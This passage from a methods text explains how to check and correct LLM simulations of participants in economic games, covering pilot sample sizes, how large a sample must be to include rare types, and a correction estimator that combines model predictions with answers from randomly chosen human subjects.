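| Finding unclear instructions | Whether the wording can mislead | Nothing beforehand; the human study will show whether the fix worked |
| Choosing which treatments to test | The order of average effects | Past experiments of the same kind, including some with no effect; then test the chosen treatments |
| Forecasting total giving | The average gift | Average gifts under the same instructions |
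| Estimating an effect for publication | The average effect itself | People randomly assigned to the same conditions |
| Setting the number of participants | The variance and the size of the effect | A human pilot or published data from the same game |
| Setting an offer, price or threshold | The share of people on each side of it | The human distribution near the threshold |
| Designing rules for groups | Types and how they react to each other | Several decisions per person, and the course of real groups |
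| Looking for people who would exploit a policy | How common rare types are | A human sample large enough to contain them |

Some of these checks need few people. The standard deviation in a pilot with 30 people will typically be off by about 13%, which makes the calculated sample size wrong by about a quarter. The simulation in the example above made it wrong by a factor of almost 19. Rare types require more people. A sample needs 29 people to have a 95% chance of including at least one member of a type that makes up 10% of the population, and 149 if the type makes up 2%. Estimating how common the type is takes many more people.

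*When simulations look right but causal effects go wrong* (2026) tested GPT, Claude and Gemini models on 11 interventions and found that reproducing people's patterns of answers did not guarantee the right treatment effects. A model that matches the distribution of human giving in the dictator game might still be wrong about how a new wording would change that giving.

A check done on one game also may not carry over to a new one. Liang points out that an economic theory's internal logic constrains its predictions in new situations, whereas a language model may behave inconsistently from one task to the next. This is a reason to test weighted motives, or the type vectors of Jackson and colleagues, on a game that was not used to fit them. The check also applies only to the model version tested. Bickley notes that companies can change or withdraw a model without notice, which can make a result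 impossible to repeat.

A simulation that fails these tests can still contribute to a human experiment if the analysis corrects its errors. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) compares strategies for getting valid causal estimates from simulations and argues that their potential depends on how well the model approximates the population. van Loon and Kanopka (2026), in *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, study several ways of combining predictions with human answers, and provide software that helps divide a budget between the two. The simplest version of the idea is

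estimate = average prediction for everyone + average of (human answer − prediction) for the people tested

Suppose a model predicts an average gift of $45 for 1,000 people. The researcher has 100 of them, chosen at random, play the game, and they give $19 less on average than the model predicted for them. Subtracting the $19 from $45 gives an estimate of $26. This estimate is right on average even if the model is bad, because the correction comes from what randomly chosen people gave.

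The predictions save money only if they vary with people's actual choices. If the model predicts $50 for everyone, the formula gives 50 + (human average − 50), which is the average of the 100 people, so the simulation adds nothing. With unlimited predictions and the best possible weight on them, the number of human subjects needed falls by a fraction r², where r is the correlation between predicted and actual choices within a condition. At r = 0.3, the study that needed 296 people per group would need about 270.
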